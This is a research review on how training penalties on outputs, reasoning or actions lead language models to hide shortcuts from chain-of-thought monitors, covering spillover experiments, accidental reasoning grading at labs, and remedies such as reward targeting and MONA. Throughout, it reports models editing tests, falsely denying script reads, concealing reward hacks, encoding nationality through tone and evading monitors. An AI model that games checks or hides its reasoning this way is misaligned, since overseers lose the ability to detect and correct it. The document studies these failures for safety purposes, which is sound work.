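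The term $r_{\text{pen}}\,g_{\text{CoT}}$ acts directly on the reasoning, although no judge has read it. Later text depends on earlier text, so a model that has just reasoned openly about a shortcut is more likely to mention it in the output. Training then makes open reasoning rarer because penalties tend to follow it, an effect called conditional feedback spillover.

Suppose that a model takes a forbidden shortcut on every problem and loses a point whenever its output mentions the shortcut. Its reasoning is candid about the shortcut 70% of the time. The output mentions the shortcut after 80% of candid reasoning and after 10% of silent reasoning, so the expected penalty is

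$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59.$$

If candid reasoning becomes rarer, falling to 10%, and nothing else changes, the expected penalty is

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.17.$$

The penalty has fallen by 71%. The model still takes the shortcut every time, and after each kind of reasoning it tends to produce the same outputs as before. But a monitor that reads the reasoning can now catch only 10% of the cases, down from 70%.

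Real training would also change the output habits, but in this example it changes the reasoning more. If training adjusts the log-odds of each habit separately, the gradient is 0.147 for candid reasoning (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7) and 0.112 for mentioning the shortcut after candid reasoning (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.2). Following the exact gradient until the expected penalty falls to 0.17 leaves the reasoning candid about 25% of the time, and the output mentions the shortcut in about half of those cases. The habits share no weights in this toy model, so all of the lost candor comes from the conditional route.

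The task reward can push the other way. Suppose the model gets the right answer 95% of the time after candid reasoning and 75% of the time after silent reasoning. Candid reasoning then adds 0.20 to the task reward but 0.70 to the penalties, so training favors silence. If the model can't solve the problem at all without writing about the shortcut, candid reasoning adds 0.95 to the task reward, which is more than the added penalty, so training favors candor. Spillover should therefore be strongest when the model can solve the problem without the words that the penalty discourages.

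The same split may explain why Yoon and colleagues saw so little spillover from answers to reasoning in their unlearning experiments. Their answer-only loss had no term for the reasoning, so it could affect the reasoning only through the shared weights. Their models and training methods differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Three tests for spillover

Drori and colleagues trained models on three tasks. In each, the model earned a reward for a correct answer and lost some of it if the output had a certain property. They then checked the reasoning for the same property, but never used that check in training. Their results are averages over ten runs.

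| Task | Model | What the penalty looked for in the output | What happened to the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submitting an answer through a terminal | Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier", or any talk of reading the checking script | Mentioned reading the script less often, while the model nearly always submitted the right answer |
| Answering questions with a hint | Qwen3-4B | Any mention of the hint | Mentioned the hint much less often, while the model still took its answer from the hint |
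| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model | The derivative written out in full | No longer contained the written-out derivative |

In the terminal task, the model gets a text puzzle and submits its answer by running a Python script that checks it. Drori and colleagues randomized the answer that the script accepts, so solving the puzzle doesn't help. The only reliable way to pass is to open the script and read the answer. A high pass rate therefore shows that the model is still using this shortcut, whatever its reasoning contains.

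An earlier research note from the same project, *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), gives pass rates for Qwen3-4B on a similar task. The model passed 93.8% of the time without a penalty and 82.6% with a penalty from an AI judge. During penalized training, the judge found less and less mention of reading the script in both the output and the reasoning.

The 11-point drop came from runs of only 10,000 episodes. In a single run of 40,000 episodes, the pass rate was 87%, and the judge's score for mentions in the reasoning had fallen to 0.05. One run can't show that the drop disappears with more training, but it gives no sign that longer training brings the mentions back, as it might if leaving them out hurts performance.

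The penalty also made the outputs less honest. In most of its attempts, the penalized model read the script and said in the same turn that it couldn't. Models trained without the penalty didn't do this. The judge had penalized an admission, and the model learned to replace it with a false denial.

Results from penalizing a single word or phrase are weaker evidence of obfuscation. When the project penalized the phrase "ground truth" in outputs, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning, but the reasoning usually still referred to the script's expected answer. A monitor that understands ordinary English would have caught that. The results with an AI judge are more informative because the judge looks for the admission in any wording.

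The question-answering task also shows whether the behavior continued, because the correct answer is random and appears only in the hint, for instance as something the user's professor said. A model that ignored the hint could only guess. The penalized model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning, which is a clear case of obfuscation.

In the polynomial task, the model learned a different method rather than obfuscating its reasoning. To differentiate $(x^2-1)(x^2-4)$, for example, a student might write the expanded derivative, $4x^3 - 10x$, and then factor it into $2x(2x^2-5)$. The product rule leads to the factored form without that expanded line. The model received worked examples that used the product rule, but it didn't use the rule until it was trained. After training with the penalty, the expanded derivative disappeared from both the reasoning and the output.

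A reader objected that the unwanted behavior was just writing the expanded derivative, and that the model had stopped doing it. Drori and colleagues agreed, describing the result as a big change in the kind of reasoning the model does and conceding that the word "obfuscate" in the title may mislead people. By that definition, penalizing the output removed the behavior from the reasoning on this task, at least under the test conditions.

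In the terminal and hint tasks, the model was penalized for mentioning the shortcut, but using it increased the task reward. Developers can create this combination by accident. A judge that sees only the output can penalize cheating only when the output reveals it, so a penalty meant for cheating works partly as a penalty for visible cheating. The better the judge is at catching cheating that the model doesn't admit to, for instance with hidden tests, the less this applies.

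Drori and colleagues conclude that output-based training generally causes spillover. In their experiments, the reasoning monitor's score fell whenever the output penalty was working and the task reward was rising, and they didn't have to search for tasks that produced the effect. But they tested only three constructed tasks, with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, which is narrow evidence for a general claim. In the tasks where obfuscation occurred, the model could also use the shortcut without writing about it. Drori and colleagues say their results are compatible with earlier findings that obfuscation doesn't seem to occur when a task requires the reasoning.

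### Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning

Each route has its own remedy. Using one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output blocks spillover through shared weights. Drori and colleagues call this "mind and face", and credit the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. The mind's weights don't change when the face learns to avoid a subject. But the mind still receives the total score, including the penalty, so it can still learn that leaving the subject out of its reasoning leads to fewer penalties.

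Reward targeting blocks the other route by deleting one term from the update:

$$r_{\text{task}}\,g_{\text{CoT}} + (r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{pen}})\,g_{\text{out}}.$$

The task reward still trains the reasoning, while the penalty applies only to output tokens. In the worked example, candid reasoning would stay at 70%. To bring the expected penalty down to 0.17, the model's output would have to mention the shortcut in only 20% of the cases where its reasoning is candid, instead of 80%. If the same model writes both the reasoning and the output, learning to do this could still make its reasoning less candid, because both depend on the same weights.

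In the terminal task, the two remedies together eliminated the spillover and kept the training reward high. In the polynomial task, they restored most of the written-out derivatives at the same training reward.

The remedies worked poorly on questions with hints. When both were used together, the monitor detected mentions of the hint about as often as without any penalty, but the training reward was close to zero. Each remedy alone also kept the reasoning readable and lowered the reward. The training reward combines the task reward with the penalty, so a value near zero could mean wrong answers, outputs that still mentioned the hint, or both.

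The paper's abstract says the remedies improve both monitorability and task performance over regular training, without mentioning this exception. In the summary published alongside the paper, Drori and colleagues more cautiously claim comparable or better performance in two of the three settings.

Separate models also need more computing power than reward targeting, which needs no second model. Both sets of weights have to stay in memory, and the face must reprocess all the text so far when it takes over. According to the research note, the total should never exceed twice the usual computation. In the terminal task with an AI judge, unoptimized runs took 30% longer for the same number of episodes. A smaller model might be good enough for the face, since turning finished reasoning into a presentable answer is the easier job.

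Both remedies preserve evidence of the shortcut, so that a monitor or a person can find the behavior and fix its cause, but they don't prevent the behavior. Reward targeting may make it harder to train away, because the penalty no longer trains the reasoning, even where that would help. Suppose the penalty is for failing hidden tests, and the model's reasoning includes a plan to hard-code the answers. Ordinary training would make that plan less common. If the penalty applies only to the output tokens, the model has to learn not to follow its plan, unless the task reward also depends on the hidden tests.

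### Does the silence carry over to new tasks?

A model might learn to leave something out of its reasoning only on the tasks it trained on, and its reasoning would then remain useful on other tasks. Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks*.

The experiment used four kinds of multiple-choice questions, each with leaked information that the instructions told the model to ignore. The leak might be incorrect scores from a grader, the user's own opinion, or a few weak tests that faulty code passes. In the fourth kind, an immoral choice benefits the user. Training rewarded the model for picking the answer that the leak favored and penalized it for revealing that it had done so.

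Mitrani and colleagues penalized the reasoning in some runs and, in others, the summary the model wrote for the user afterward. In each run, they trained the model on three of the four kinds of question, plus 800 ordinary exam questions to keep its general behavior steady. They then tested it on the fourth kind and on a new set of medical questions in which a user states a false and dangerous belief. They repeated the training with four random seeds.

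| Where the penalty applied | On the training tasks | On unseen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Almost always exploited the leak, and the monitor flagged almost none of the reasoning | Continued to exploit the leak, with detection near zero |
| Summary only | Trained to exploit the leak without revealing it in the summary | Exploited the leak more as training went on, while the reasoning mentioned it less |

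The summary-only result extends the finding of Drori and colleagues. The reasoning became uninformative on questions unlike any in training, although no judge had scored it. In one medical example, the model chose a user's essential-oil remedy for a burn over correct first aid, and its reasoning gave a monitor no sign that the model was deferring to the user.

The published graphs show the clearest examples from four runs, so they establish that the silence can carry over but not how often it does. The experiment also cannot show whether penalizing reasoning or penalizing summaries does more damage, because Mitrani and colleagues made the summary penalty stricter to imitate the heavier pressure that real training puts on final outputs.

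During training, the leaked information always appeared between special tags, so a model could have learned a rule about the tags instead of a general habit. To check this, Mitrani and colleagues wrote the leaks into the questions as ordinary prose. Their graphs for Qwen3-8B with penalized reasoning show that the model's silence about the leaks depended partly on the format. The silence carried over to prose when they had held out the code questions or the grader's scores, but not when they had held out the questions with a user's opinion. The run that held out the immoral choices gave mixed results.

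None of these tasks required the model to reason about the leak before using it. A small model can pick the answer its user prefers without writing down why, but it may not be able to plan a long sequence of actions without some of the plan showing up in its reasoning. Mitrani and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether the results hold for other model families and for the largest models.

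### Larger models and ordinary rewards

Small models may also exaggerate the effect. A commenter on the research note argued that if a model doesn't clearly distinguish its reasoning from its final response, it will treat a penalty on one as a penalty on both. A more capable model might keep the two apart, which would weaken the effect that comes through shared weights. But the training update would still directly discourage candid reasoning if that reasoning makes a penalized output more likely.

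*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a larger model, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write stories. The reward model had learned from people's preferences and scored only the finished story. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", and the share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from had risen from 1% to 59%. The reward model's scores kept rising while the score on a separate writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

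In that run, a score on the output changed more than half of the reasoning traces in a recognizable way, in a model several times larger than those in the terminal and hint tasks. The reward was of a common kind, and nobody had designed the run to produce spillover. This isn't a case of obfuscation, because naming a forum conceals nothing and the reward included no penalties. Baldo and colleagues' remedy adds penalties for bad habits in the finished responses, which could in principle spill over into the reasoning too.

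It is unknown whether spillover has already made the most advanced models harder to monitor. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), the AI safety organization Redwood Research calls it very plausible that spillover from output training affects monitorability more than OpenAI's accidental grading of a small amount of reasoning. Redwood says the same of training on text from earlier models, which can pass on their reasoning habits. It warns against concentrating too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning, because that alone may not keep the reasoning informative. Drori and colleagues ask developers who cite readable reasoning as evidence of safety to explain what they did about spillover.

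Developers may be able to repair the damage afterward. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a further round of training that rewards reasoning that is informative about the output that follows. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and output. A piece of reasoning scores well if it makes the output it was paired with much more likely than the other pieces do. The method also penalizes changes in how the model gets from a given piece of reasoning to an output, which discourages the model from inventing a private code.

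One test used a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects while keeping its reasoning vague. Before the repair, it denied 55.6% of the defects, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. Afterward, it denied 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those denials. The model had learned to be vague from documents describing a monitor. Of the other two damaged models in the study, one had been through training that shortened its reasoning, and the other had been trained directly against a monitor. The study therefore did not test the repair on a model whose reasoning became less revealing because its outputs were penalized.

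## What happens when the reasoning itself is penalized?

Penalizing a model's reasoning can reduce misbehavior, but the reasoning may then stop revealing the misbehavior that remains. Baker and colleagues found both effects in the same coding agent. They argue that this complicates the traditional view, held by Ought among others, that process supervision is the safer choice.

### A coding agent that could edit its tests

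Baker and colleagues gave a reasoning model small codebases in which some tests failed, and rewarded it for making all the tests pass. The prompt told the model not to change the tests or the testing framework, but nothing prevented it from doing so. They deliberately left this kind of cheating possible because a program can easily detect it, while cheating is usually hard to measure.

They counted a solution as cheating if the final code passed every test as the agent had left them but failed at least one of the original tests. This count would miss an agent that hard-coded the expected answers without changing the tests, so the measured rate is a lower bound. They inspected the solutions and found that editing the tests was the exploit the agent learned most easily.

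When the agent was rewarded only for passing tests, it cheated more and more as training went on, and it was open about this in its reasoning. The monitor was OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompted to look for cheating. It read only the reasoning, and by halfway through training it caught nearly every case.

Baker and colleagues then trained a second agent with a stricter reward:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all tests pass}] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{the monitor does not flag the reasoning}].$$

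Each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the agent received no reward for a passing solution if the monitor flagged its reasoning.

Throughout training, the second agent solved more tasks honestly than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall (the share of cheating it caught) fell to nearly zero. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of the work, concludes that penalizing bad thoughts "doesn't stop the majority of misbehavior." A developer relying only on the monitor would have seen flagged cheating almost disappear and might have concluded that the penalty had worked.

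The summary includes a sample of reasoning from each agent. The first agent writes that it can define a function to skip every test, then adds that function. The second begins with "Nothing problematic here", discusses why a counter might be going up when it shouldn't, and settles on a repair. It then deletes the check that the counter equals zero. The only hint of this in its reasoning is the last line, which mentions adapting the test as an alternative to the repair.

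The second agent could hide such a simple cheat only because the monitor didn't see its edits. A monitor that also read the edits could have noticed the missing check, but Baker and colleagues withheld them to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning.

Monitoring a model's reasoning can still catch exploits that monitoring only its actions would miss. In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues monitored one of OpenAI's most advanced models during its training, without including the monitor in the reward. The model discovered two exploits that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that skipped them. A monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught 60% of these cases, while one that also saw the reasoning caught 95%. A developer who penalizes the reasoning risks losing that advantage.

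### Why light pressure helped and heavy pressure did not

Early in training, an agent that is about to cheat usually writes its plan down first, so penalizing the plan mostly penalizes cheating. But if the agent occasionally cheats without writing the plan down, it gets the full reward, and further training makes this kind of cheating more common.

This can be worked out in a toy model. Suppose that an agent can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat silently, and that before training it does so 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. Honest work passes the tests 40% of the time, and cheating always passes. The monitor flags all the open cheating and nothing else. If training maximizes the reward while a second term holds the model near its starting point, the best policy is

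$$\pi(k) \propto \pi_0(k)\, e^{\,s\,r_k},$$

where $\pi_0(k)$ is the starting share of strategy $k$, $r_k$ is its average reward and $s$ is the strength of optimization.

| Strength $s$ | Honest work | Open cheating | Silent cheating | Cheating the monitor catches | Total cheating if there were no penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 97.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 77% | 15% | 8% | 66% | 80% |
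| 5 | 70% | 6% | 24% | 21% | 93% |
| 10 | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

During training, the penalized agent cheats less than the unpenalized one at every optimization strength, as in the experiment. Light optimization also makes it more honest than it was at the start. Heavier optimization favors the behavior with the highest reward, and silent cheating gets more reward than honest work that passes only 40% of the time. If honest work always passed, silent cheating would have no advantage and would stay one-sixtieth as common as honest work, however long training ran. The penalty therefore does the most damage on tasks that the agent can't yet solve honestly.

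The toy model leaves out that real training improves the agent's honest work and that some cheats need written planning, both of which would help the developer. Baker and colleagues expect complex hacks to be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, although they also expect more capable models to get better at carrying them out that way.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how much repeated attempts help a model conceal a hack. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports asking the model to rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that Anthropic's training monitor reliably caught. With a single attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. The model then got up to ten rounds, with five variants in each, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds.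 With these repeated attempts, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue.

Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. But a developer who includes a monitor in the reward gives the model repeated attempts with feedback. The feedback is cruder than in the test, since the model receives only a score, but the model gets far more attempts.

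A monitor can also reduce cheating without being part of the reward. Baker and colleagues used theirs as a filter, sampling up to 32 solutions to each task until the monitor accepted one. Early in training, the penalized agent produced more honest solutions under this filter than the unpenalized agent and cheated at the same rate. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among the penalized agent's accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the unpenalized agent's stayed low. Midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the unpenalized agent's solutions to a task, but a developer can see that kind of failure.

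In principle, a developer could apply the penalty early and stop before the agent learns to hide. Baker and colleagues could see when the agent began to hide only because they had built tasks where they could measure cheating without relying on the monitor. Most real tasks have no such measure. OpenAI's summary recommends against strong pressure on the reasoning of advanced models and advises extreme caution even with light pressure.

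### A similar pattern at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar change in a small training run that was not part of any production model. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) write that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning. They give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize its models' reasoning.

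*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and open ones falling from 89 to 80. In that case, the model still revealed nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so a monitor that understood the reasoning would have lost much less than the 61% drop in vocabulary suggests. The model may have discussed each of those hacks more briefly or in less obvious words.

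Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in hacking terms. It is much weaker evidence that the pressure caused the rise in hacking, since an agent tends to exploit a flawed reward more as training goes on, as Baker and colleagues' unpenalized agent did.

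The effect was less extreme than in Baker and colleagues' experiment, where the monitor ended up catching almost nothing. This may be because their model could earn reward only if it passed the monitor. The two studies also used different models, tasks and measures of hacking, so comparing them can't establish how much pressure a developer could safely apply.

Cheng notes that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. A model with this ability should be more able to leave things out of its reasoning if training favors omitting them. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often the model leaves things out unprompted, or whether training pressure on its reasoning produced the ability.

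### Accidental exposure at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic disclosed in the April update that a technical error had given reward code access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

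The 8% doesn't measure how strongly training pushed on the reasoning. A program that checks a finished spreadsheet might ignore the reasoning even when it has access to it. But in some cases the reward code included preference models, which score responses by how much people are likely to approve of them. These models could easily give lower scores to reasoning that reads badly. Anthropic accepts that the error would have led to some supervision of the reasoning.

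Anthropic doesn't know whether this significantly changed how the model reasons. It thinks this could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or its ability to keep secrets. The error was limited to three areas, which is only partly reassuring because the silence that Mitrani and colleagues trained into small models carried over to new kinds of question.

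SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models succeeded roughly 0% of the time. Mythos Preview was also more capable in general, so the error may have had nothing to do with the increase. Anthropic found no sign, at least in mathematics, that the model had begun to reason in a private code. Measuring the error's effect would require a copy of the model trained without the error.

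Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a separate error that exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to oversight, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also discusses exposure, and Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers that part under a heading about the reasoning facing grading pressure "quite a lot."

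Redwood argues that a simple check, reading the exact input to the reward function for 100 random episodes, would probably have found the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the sample would have had a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode. For the smaller error, the chance would have been only about 1%, so Redwood also suggests an automated test in which a developer changes the reasoning in a recorded episode, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the reward changes.

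Redwood currently guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their thinking into their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that this is largely because training has in effect discouraged candid reasoning. It doubts that the accidents are the main cause and instead suspects feedback spillover, because Claude models sometimes do their thinking in the output.

OpenAI's own accidents affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read those models' reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would do damage. Redwood Research reviewed the investigation and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

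These accidents are consistent with Baker and colleagues' result. Their monitor looked specifically for signs of cheating in every episode, and cheating was the easiest way to pass the tests. A grader that happens to see some reasoning in a minority of tasks creates much less incentive for the model to hide anything in particular.

### Teaching safe reasoning by example

Developers can give a model examples of good reasoning to imitate instead of penalizing bad reasoning. The best-known version is deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which the model reasons through written safety rules before it answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this as an extension of process supervision to safety. Fine-tuning supervises the reasoning directly, and reinforcement learning then refines it.

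*AdvChain* (2025) sets out the general recipe. Each training example contains a harmful prompt $x$, a chain of reasoning $c_{\text{safe}}$ that identifies the risk and justifies a refusal, and a safe final answer $a_{\text{safe}}$, which is usually the refusal itself. The ordinary language-modeling loss on such an example has two parts:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c_{\text{safe}} \mid x)\; -\; \log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{safe}} \mid x, c_{\text{safe}}).$$

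Minimizing the first part teaches the model to write the safe reasoning, and minimizing the second teaches it to follow that reasoning with the safe answer.

This could plausibly change behavior as well as wording, because the reasoning can influence the answer. *RAPO* (2026) treats the reasoning as context for the answer and represents each safety-related step as a concept paired with a judgment. If a user asks how to make a bomb, the model may first write that making a bomb is harmful. It then generates its answer with that judgment in context, which should make a refusal more likely.

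Safer reasoning doesn't always lead to a safer answer, however. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) studies models that reason about images as well as text, and has each model produce its own safe examples with some guidance. A hint made the reasoning safer but didn't reliably improve the final decision. Supplying the correct answer made final responses safer, but the model then refused more requests it should have accepted. Combining context with guidance on the reasoning improved both, but final responses were still less safe than they could have been.

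The paper concludes that developers must guide the reasoning and the final response separately. Its method first obtains a corrected chain of reasoning, then generates a response from it using separate guidance. Yan and colleagues' unlearning experiments suggested the same.

*AdvChain* argues that training models to imitate safe reasoning chains has fundamental limitations, and reports a "snowball effect" in reasoning models aligned this way. One reason to expect problems is that a model trained only on examples that go smoothly from a harmful request to a refusal never practices recovering from a bad step halfway through.

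A lower rate of harmful answers wouldn't be enough to show that imitation avoids the problems of penalties, because Baker and colleagues' penalized agent also misbehaved less. A more informative measure is the share of the remaining harmful answers that a monitor can catch by reading the reasoning. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how deliberative alignment affects this share.

### Why examples and penalties may differ

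Some methods reward safe reasoning instead of penalizing unsafe reasoning. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) proposes fine-tuning a model on annotated reasoning, then using reinforcement learning with a process reward model that assesses the safety of intermediate steps. In many algorithms, rewarding safe reasoning has the same effect as penalizing unsafe reasoning. For example, GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so scoring safe reasoning 1 and unsafe reasoning 0 produces the same update as scoring them 0 and −1. Either way, a model can score well by writing reasoning that only looks safe.

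Imitation differs from scoring because an example specifies what the model should write. A score applies to whatever the model produces, so training reinforces silent cheating if it scores well. Training on an example makes that text more likely and, since probabilities add up to one, makes other texts less likely overall, including both silent and open cheating.

If training on honest solutions halves both kinds of cheating in the toy model, the agent works honestly 80% of the time, cheats openly 19.5% and cheats silently 0.5%. The monitor still catches 97.5% of the cheating. The penalty at strength 3 produced a similar amount of honest work, 77%, but the monitor caught only 66% of the cheating.

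This is a favorable case, because it assumes the examples show complete, honest solutions to the same kind of task. Examples that pair harmful requests with refusals contain nothing about difficult coding problems. A model trained on them might learn to write careful, responsible-sounding reasoning everywhere, but learn nothing about whether to edit the tests. On a coding task, it could closely resemble the agent Baker and colleagues penalized.

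Training a model to imitate examples can also suppress a behavior without removing it. Yoon and colleagues' model, for instance, learned from examples to give responses claiming ignorance of facts it still retained.

Training on a model's transcripts can also pass on the effects of old penalties. Anthropic began Mythos Preview's training with supervised learning on transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones. This chain includes models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If those models left such content out, later models may have learned to do the same, even though nothing in the transcripts looks wrong.

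The outcome also depends on the training that follows the imitation stage. Baker and colleagues warn that fine-tuning could introduce reasoning that is harder to monitor, and that later reinforcement learning could strengthen it. They suggest that supervising only part of the reasoning might keep some of the benefits while leaving the rest of the reasoning available for monitoring, but they didn't test this.

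Examples and penalties may differ mainly in whether the same training also rewards the unwanted behavior. Baker and colleagues' agent had an incentive to hide its cheating because successful cheating still earned the task reward. Plain imitation has no task reward, and a penalty can also be used without one. For example, after early versions of Mythos Preview took destructive or unauthorized actions to finish their work, Anthropic added training environments that reward the model only for avoiding such actions. They don't reward completing the task, because doing so could encourage more covert versions of the same behavior.

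The toy model shows why this could help even when the monitor is easy to fool. If open cheating scores −1 and everything else scores 0, training no longer favors silent cheating over honest work. Under heavy optimization, open cheating disappears, and silent cheating, which the monitor cannot detect, settles at about 1.6% of runs instead of rising toward 100%.

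## Does judging each action of an agent remove more than judging its result?

Judging each action can remove misbehavior that judging only the result would reinforce. This works only if the judge can recognize a bad action and no later reward makes up for the penalty. Otherwise the agent may keep misbehaving, sometimes in ways that are harder to spot.

An agent's actions are a better target for penalties than its reasoning. A sentence of reasoning only describes the unwanted behavior, so a model can leave the sentence out and still misbehave, as Baker and colleagues' coding agent did. An action such as deleting a test is the unwanted behavior, so if the judge is shown every deletion, the agent can't keep deleting tests without being penalized.

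The agent may still reach the same result another way. It might overwrite the test file with an empty one, which a judge that checks for deletions would miss. Or it might spread the harm over several actions, none of which looks wrong on its own.

### How rewarding results teaches preparation

Camera Dropbox, a small grid game from the *MONA* experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, is a simple example of harm spread over several actions. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The game ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, so the intended result is one box and one point. But the agent can first block the camera's view with a box and then score twice.

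The agent is supposed to push boxes, so no single push looks like cheating. But pushes that block the camera tend to precede a two-point result, so rewarding the result reinforces them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data released with the original experiment. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in 0% and played as intended in 99.9%.

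In the coding task, where the agent writes tests and then code to pass them, the preparation developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote decent code, but its tests had begun to cover fewer kinds of input. For a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a string, it tested only single words and an empty string. By about 500 steps, it was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Each of those tests was correct, so a judge that checked only correctness had no reason to mark them down.

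### What MONA counts

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In state $s_i$, training favors the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer may be a person or a model. No reward from a later step enters the sum.

Suppose an agent can either prepare an exploit or work honestly. Neither action earns an immediate reward, but preparing the exploit leads to a final reward of 1.0, while honest work leads to 0.6. The overseer, however, gives preparing the exploit an approval of 0.2 and honest work 0.7.

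| | Final reward alone | Final reward plus approval | Final reward plus one-tenth of approval | MONA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Prepare the exploit** | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 0.2 |
| **Work honestly** | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

Training on the final reward alone favors the exploit. Adding the approval at full weight is just enough to reverse this, but training favors the exploit again if the weight falls below 0.8. In the coding experiment, the score for the tests had one-tenth the weight of the score for the code. A developer who hasn't noticed an exploit doesn't know how much reward it earns, so they can't know what weight would be enough. MONA doesn't require such a weight, because the reward from the exploit is never credited to the step that prepared for it.

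Farquhar and colleagues also prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward, whereas MONA gives it an incentive to influence only the current state, reward and approval. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The proof also doesn't rule out multi-step exploits altogether, since an agent may still carry one out if the preparatory steps happen to earn high approval.

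MONA also worked on an agent that already cheated. When training in Camera Dropbox began from an agent that always blocked the camera, MONA replaced the cheating with the intended behavior in about as many training steps as it took to learn that behavior from scratch. So MONA doesn't depend on keeping the agent from discovering the exploit. This isn't evidence of removal in the strict sense, because the experiment didn't include retraining the agent with ordinary rewards to see how fast the cheating returned.

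### Hiding information in an action

In the third *MONA* experiment, the action is a piece of writing, so the difference between an action and a report is less clear. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a loan application and summarizes it without the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the loan using only its summary. A monitor reads the summary and penalizes any reference to nationality.

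The applications are synthetic. The applicant's nationality always matches the correct decision (accept if Welsh, reject if English), while cash flow matches it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, so an agent that relies on cash flow can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while receiving almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In its summary for one Welsh teacher, it described the loan as small and the finances as manageable. For an English teacher with the same facts, it stressed how little money the teacher had left over. When Farquhar and colleagues switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the switch.

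In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it, so the penalty can't have caused the concealment. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training, and that this tendency shaped what it learned.

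This weakens the case for judging each action. An agent can pass information to its later steps through emails, code comments or notes to itself, and a judge may approve every one of these messages. MONA removes the reward for passing information this way but doesn't help the judge notice it.

### The cost in performance

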